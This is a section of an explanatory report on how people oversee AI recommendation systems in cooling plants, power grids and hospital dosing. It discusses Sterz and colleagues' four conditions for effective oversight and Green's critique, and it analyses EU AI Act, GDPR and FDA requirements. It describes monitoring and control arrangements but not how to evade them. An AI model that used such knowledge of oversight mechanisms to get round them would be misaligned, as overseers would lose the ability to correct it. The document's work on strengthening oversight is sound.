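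A plant's engineers could collect better evidence before relying on operators as a safeguard. They could insert faulty recommendations into simulator training sessions, some with obvious errors and others with small ones. One group of operators would see only the recommendation, objective and limits, and another would also see the predicted consequences. The engineers would count how many bad recommendations each group accepted and how many good ones it rejected. They would need to make the faults rare and repeat the sessions over months, because an operator who expects a fault in every session will be more alert than one on an ordinary night shift.

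## What meaningful oversight requires in theory and in law

An operator who can spot a faulty recommendation in a training session still needs the authority, time and will to reject one on a real shift. Many laws and guidelines call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight without defining it. The information an operator needs depends on the purpose of the oversight. To prevent harm, the operator needs information that exposes bad recommendations, but if the aim is only to have somebody to hold responsible, a record of the operator's name is enough.

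### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main aim is to reduce risk. They describe oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system or its effects. That person is effective only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives no such power.
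- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would avert it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles might be so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the power to override it to do harm.

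How much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together define moral responsibility. By this definition, a doctor who could not have recognised a bad dose is not morally responsible for accepting it, even if the hospital's rules name that doctor as the overseer.

Surface-level transparency helps only with epistemic access, and less than one might expect. Every recommendation on the screen already satisfies the enforced action constraints, so the operator can't use those constraints to identify bad recommendations.

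Better information also can't make up for a missing condition. Time pressure can leave a well-informed operator unable to act. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report whenever they override the system, they may let an output stand because they believe they couldn't justify overriding it. A grid company that judges its operators on cost, for example, creates a role conflict by giving them a reason to accept a cheap remedy that they ought to reject.

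### Green's objection and the best reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most people can't do what such policies require of them. Green surveyed 41 policy documents. Under those that call for meaningful oversight, people should be free to override the algorithm, should understand it, and should weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

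Green finds little evidence that human overrides, explanations, transparency or training protect people. Judges often override risk scores in harsher and racially biased ways. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and in research that Green cites, transparency about a model made people worse at detecting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green also argues that a useless safeguard does harm because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if the scores are not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use them.

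Oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the companies and the chief more responsible, since the companies chose to sell the system and the chief chose to use it.

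Sterz and colleagues answer that we should not give up on oversight before working out what makes it effective. They point to cases where people caught a system's errors, and to designs that help. For example, a program can offer a set of answers that includes the correct one with at least a chosen probability, and involve a person only if the set contains more than one answer. In some tasks, having people choose from such a set made the combined decisions of person and program more accurate.

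The evidence about judges may also be a poor guide to control rooms. A judge may wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffends, while a chiller operator can read the water temperature within minutes. And the doctors in the simulated ward stopped 83% of unsafe doses, though they also stopped 29% of safe ones. Whether a check like theirs is worth having depends on how often the system is wrong and what each mistake costs. Suppose a share $p$ of recommendations is unsafe, carrying out an unsafe one does harm $H$, and stopping a safe one costs $C$. Compared with carrying out everything automatically, the doctors do more good than harm if

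$$0.83\,p\,H > 0.29\,(1-p)\,C .$$

If one recommendation in three is unsafe, as in the experiment, $H$ needs to be only 0.7 times $C$, but if one in 100 is unsafe, $H$ must be about 35 times $C$. A fatal dose compared with a few minutes' delay easily meets that condition, while a slightly wasteful chiller setting may not.

Green also opposes letting algorithms run unsupervised, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Those experiments could test whether the four conditions are met.

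Green also proposes matching the human role to the task. An algorithm can mostly decide alone if the decision needs little individual judgement and tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. That fits the cooling plants and the Swiss reserve-power tool, whose operators asked for automation. People should decide without the algorithm when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unproven. By that standard, the AI Clinician should not yet be advising doctors about real patients.

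Green argues that even perfect oversight would make a system with an unjust purpose look respectable. This hardly matters for a chiller plant, but it could in a hospital. A doctor who catches every dangerous dose still can't correct an objective that rewards survival but ignores severe disability.

### Who needs to see what

Operators judge one recommendation at a time, usually in minutes. Engineers and outside researchers found most of the known faults in the AI Clinician and the early chiller network, and they needed far longer. It therefore makes sense to divide the inspection among people with different questions to answer:

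| Person and question | Objective and reward weights | Constraints | Test records | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: should I accept this recommendation? | Yes, as trade-off rates, with an alert when they change | Yes, with their current values | A short list of conditions in which the system is unreliable | No |
| Engineer: is this version fit for service? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full | When tests leave a question open |
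| Auditor: are the engineers' claims true? | Yes, with the reasons for each choice | Yes, with a log of breaches | Yes, and the means to run new tests | On request |
| Regulator: may anyone use the system for this purpose? | Yes | Yes | Yes, above all trials and incident reports | Through specialists, if other evidence is not enough |

Operators also need the predicted consequences of the recommendation and its main alternatives, which none of these columns covers. Auditors should not work for the team whose claims they check, because that creates the kind of role conflict Sterz and colleagues warn about.

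All four roles need some causal power as well as information. An auditor who finds that a controller relies on a drifting thermometer achieves little if nobody has to act on the finding. Operators need a quick way to reject a recommendation, and engineers and regulators need the power to withdraw the system.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places separate duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use it. Most of the duties relevant here cover only "high-risk" systems. Those duties are not yet in force, so any account of how they apply to a reinforcement-learning system, including the one below, is analysis and not legal authority.

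A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components in electricity supply. It can also be high-risk as a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside certification under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

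The same amendment excludes systems used solely to optimise performance from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An energy-saving chiller controller would therefore probably not be high-risk, but a tool that recommends how to relieve overloaded power lines might be.

**Article 13** requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it can cause harm. They must also cover oversight measures, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs (European Union, 2024). An objective, a list of reward weights and a list of constraints would fall well short of these requirements, mainly because they include no test results. The article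 does not require deployers to understand network weights. How far providers must explain individual outputs is unsettled, and the technical standards that should help settle it are late.

**Article 14** covers human oversight. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that the European Commission's *Article 14* describes as proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article lists five things the overseers must be able to do, as far as appropriate:

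| What overseers must be able to do | Would the objective, reward weights and constraints be enough? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | No. They also need test results and a record of normal behaviour |
| Stay aware of automation bias | No. This depends on training and working conditions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Unsettled. The objective shows what a setting is for, but not why the system chose it |
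| Disregard, override or reverse the output | No. They need the authority and a practical way to do it |
| Stop the system safely | No. They need a stop button or similar procedure |

Sterz and colleagues point out that this list omits the system's inputs. A doctor who doesn't know that the AI Clinician had no information about a patient's cancer could interpret its output correctly and still be misled. Sterz and colleagues also find that the wording varies so much in precision, from a specific stop button to a vague "understanding", that courts will have to decide what effective oversight means.

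**Article 26** of the European Union's text (2024) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. No display can satisfy this requirement, because it concerns staffing. A plant could show its operators everything and still violate the article by giving one person six screens to watch.

**Article 86** gives people the right to ask the deployer for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Union, 2024). The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's objective might help to explain its role, but the main elements of a decision about one person would normally include facts about that person.

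This right applies only to Annex III systems. It excludes safety components in infrastructure such as electricity, heating and road traffic, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right (European Union, 2024). Its start date is less clear than those of the other articles. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, which would start on 2 August 2026, but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It is therefore debatable whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

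The Act lets only specialists inspect the network's internals. Under its Annex VII, the body that certifies a system can see the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to judge compliance and has tried other reasonable means without success. The European Union's amendment keeps this provision for medical devices.

### Explaining "the logic involved"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is automated. The leading case began when a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

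In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

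Under this ruling, a reinforcement-learning system's network weights are nearly irrelevant to the person asking. The objective, reward weights and constraints are among the system's principles, but they alone would probably not be enough, because they are the same for everyone and don't show how the system used one person's data. A counterfactual explanation comes much closer to what the Court described. For example, it could state that the system would have recommended no vasopressor if the patient's blood pressure had been 70 instead of 55.

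It is less clear when the right applies to decision support, because a person makes the final choice. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts an earlier case, SCHUFA, in which the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A doctor who follows nearly all of a system's recommendations might also be drawing strongly on them, but SCHUFA concerned a lender and a separate credit agency, not staff using their own employer's software.

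### US rules on reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software if it counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The FDA issued this version on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January.

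Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, including those from a "signal acquisition system" (quoted in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the other three. The software must work with medical information, support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

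The objective, reward weights and constraints would probably not meet the last criterion, because a reward that is the same for every patient doesn't show a doctor the basis for one patient's dose. The National Law Review reports that the software should provide relevant patient-specific information, along with what is known and unknown, so that professionals can use their own judgement. Showing the predicted effects of each dose, with their uncertainty, would come closer to meeting the criterion. But if those predictions come from a network that doctors can't interpret, it is unsettled whether a doctor who sees them has reviewed the basis for the recommendation or only more of the software's output.

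The new guidance is more flexible in some ways. It more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The FDA has also removed most of the language that automatically ruled out software for urgent decisions. According to the National Law Review, the agency will instead consider urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis for a recommendation.

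### A hospital with a dosing recommender

Suppose a hospital in the EU wants a system like the AI Clinician to recommend vasopressor doses. Every hour the screen shows a dose, the objective (survival after 90 days) and the maximum dose allowed. The doctor can accept, change or reject the recommendation.

If the system needs outside certification as a medical device, it will be high-risk from 2 August 2028. The hospital could not rely on the current screen to meet Articles 13 and 14. The Commission may limit those two articles for products whose own laws give equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the limits apply. It cannot use this power to limit the hospital's duty under Article 26 to provide staff who are trained and have enough authority.

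An older system might be exempt from these duties for a while. If the provider sold the same model before August 2028, the Act applies only after a significant change to the system's design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Regular retraining leaves the layers and the objective unchanged but can change every dose, and nobody has settled whether it counts as a significant change.

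The patient would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because Annex III covers emergency triage but not dosing. The GDPR might still apply if the doctors accepted almost every dose the system recommended. Records of how often they reject or change a dose would then be evidence in a legal dispute as well as a check on automation bias.

In the United States, the same system would probably count as a medical device, however much its screen showed, because it analyses repeated readings from patient monitors. The provider would then have to meet the FDA's device rules, and a clearer display could not replace evidence that the system is safe and works.

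Under either set of rules, the hospital could do much more than display the objective. For each dose, the screen could show which facts about the patient the system used, the predicted blood pressure, and how often doctors had given that dose to similar patients. With that last figure, a doctor would have had a warning about the AI Clinician's strange recommendation for the heart-surgery patient. Before using the system on patients, the hospital could also test whether its doctors notice planted errors.

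It would also have to give someone the authority to switch the recommender off for the whole ward. A doctor who rejects a bad dose protects one patient, but the same fault could affect the next patient an hour later, when a more junior doctor is on duty.
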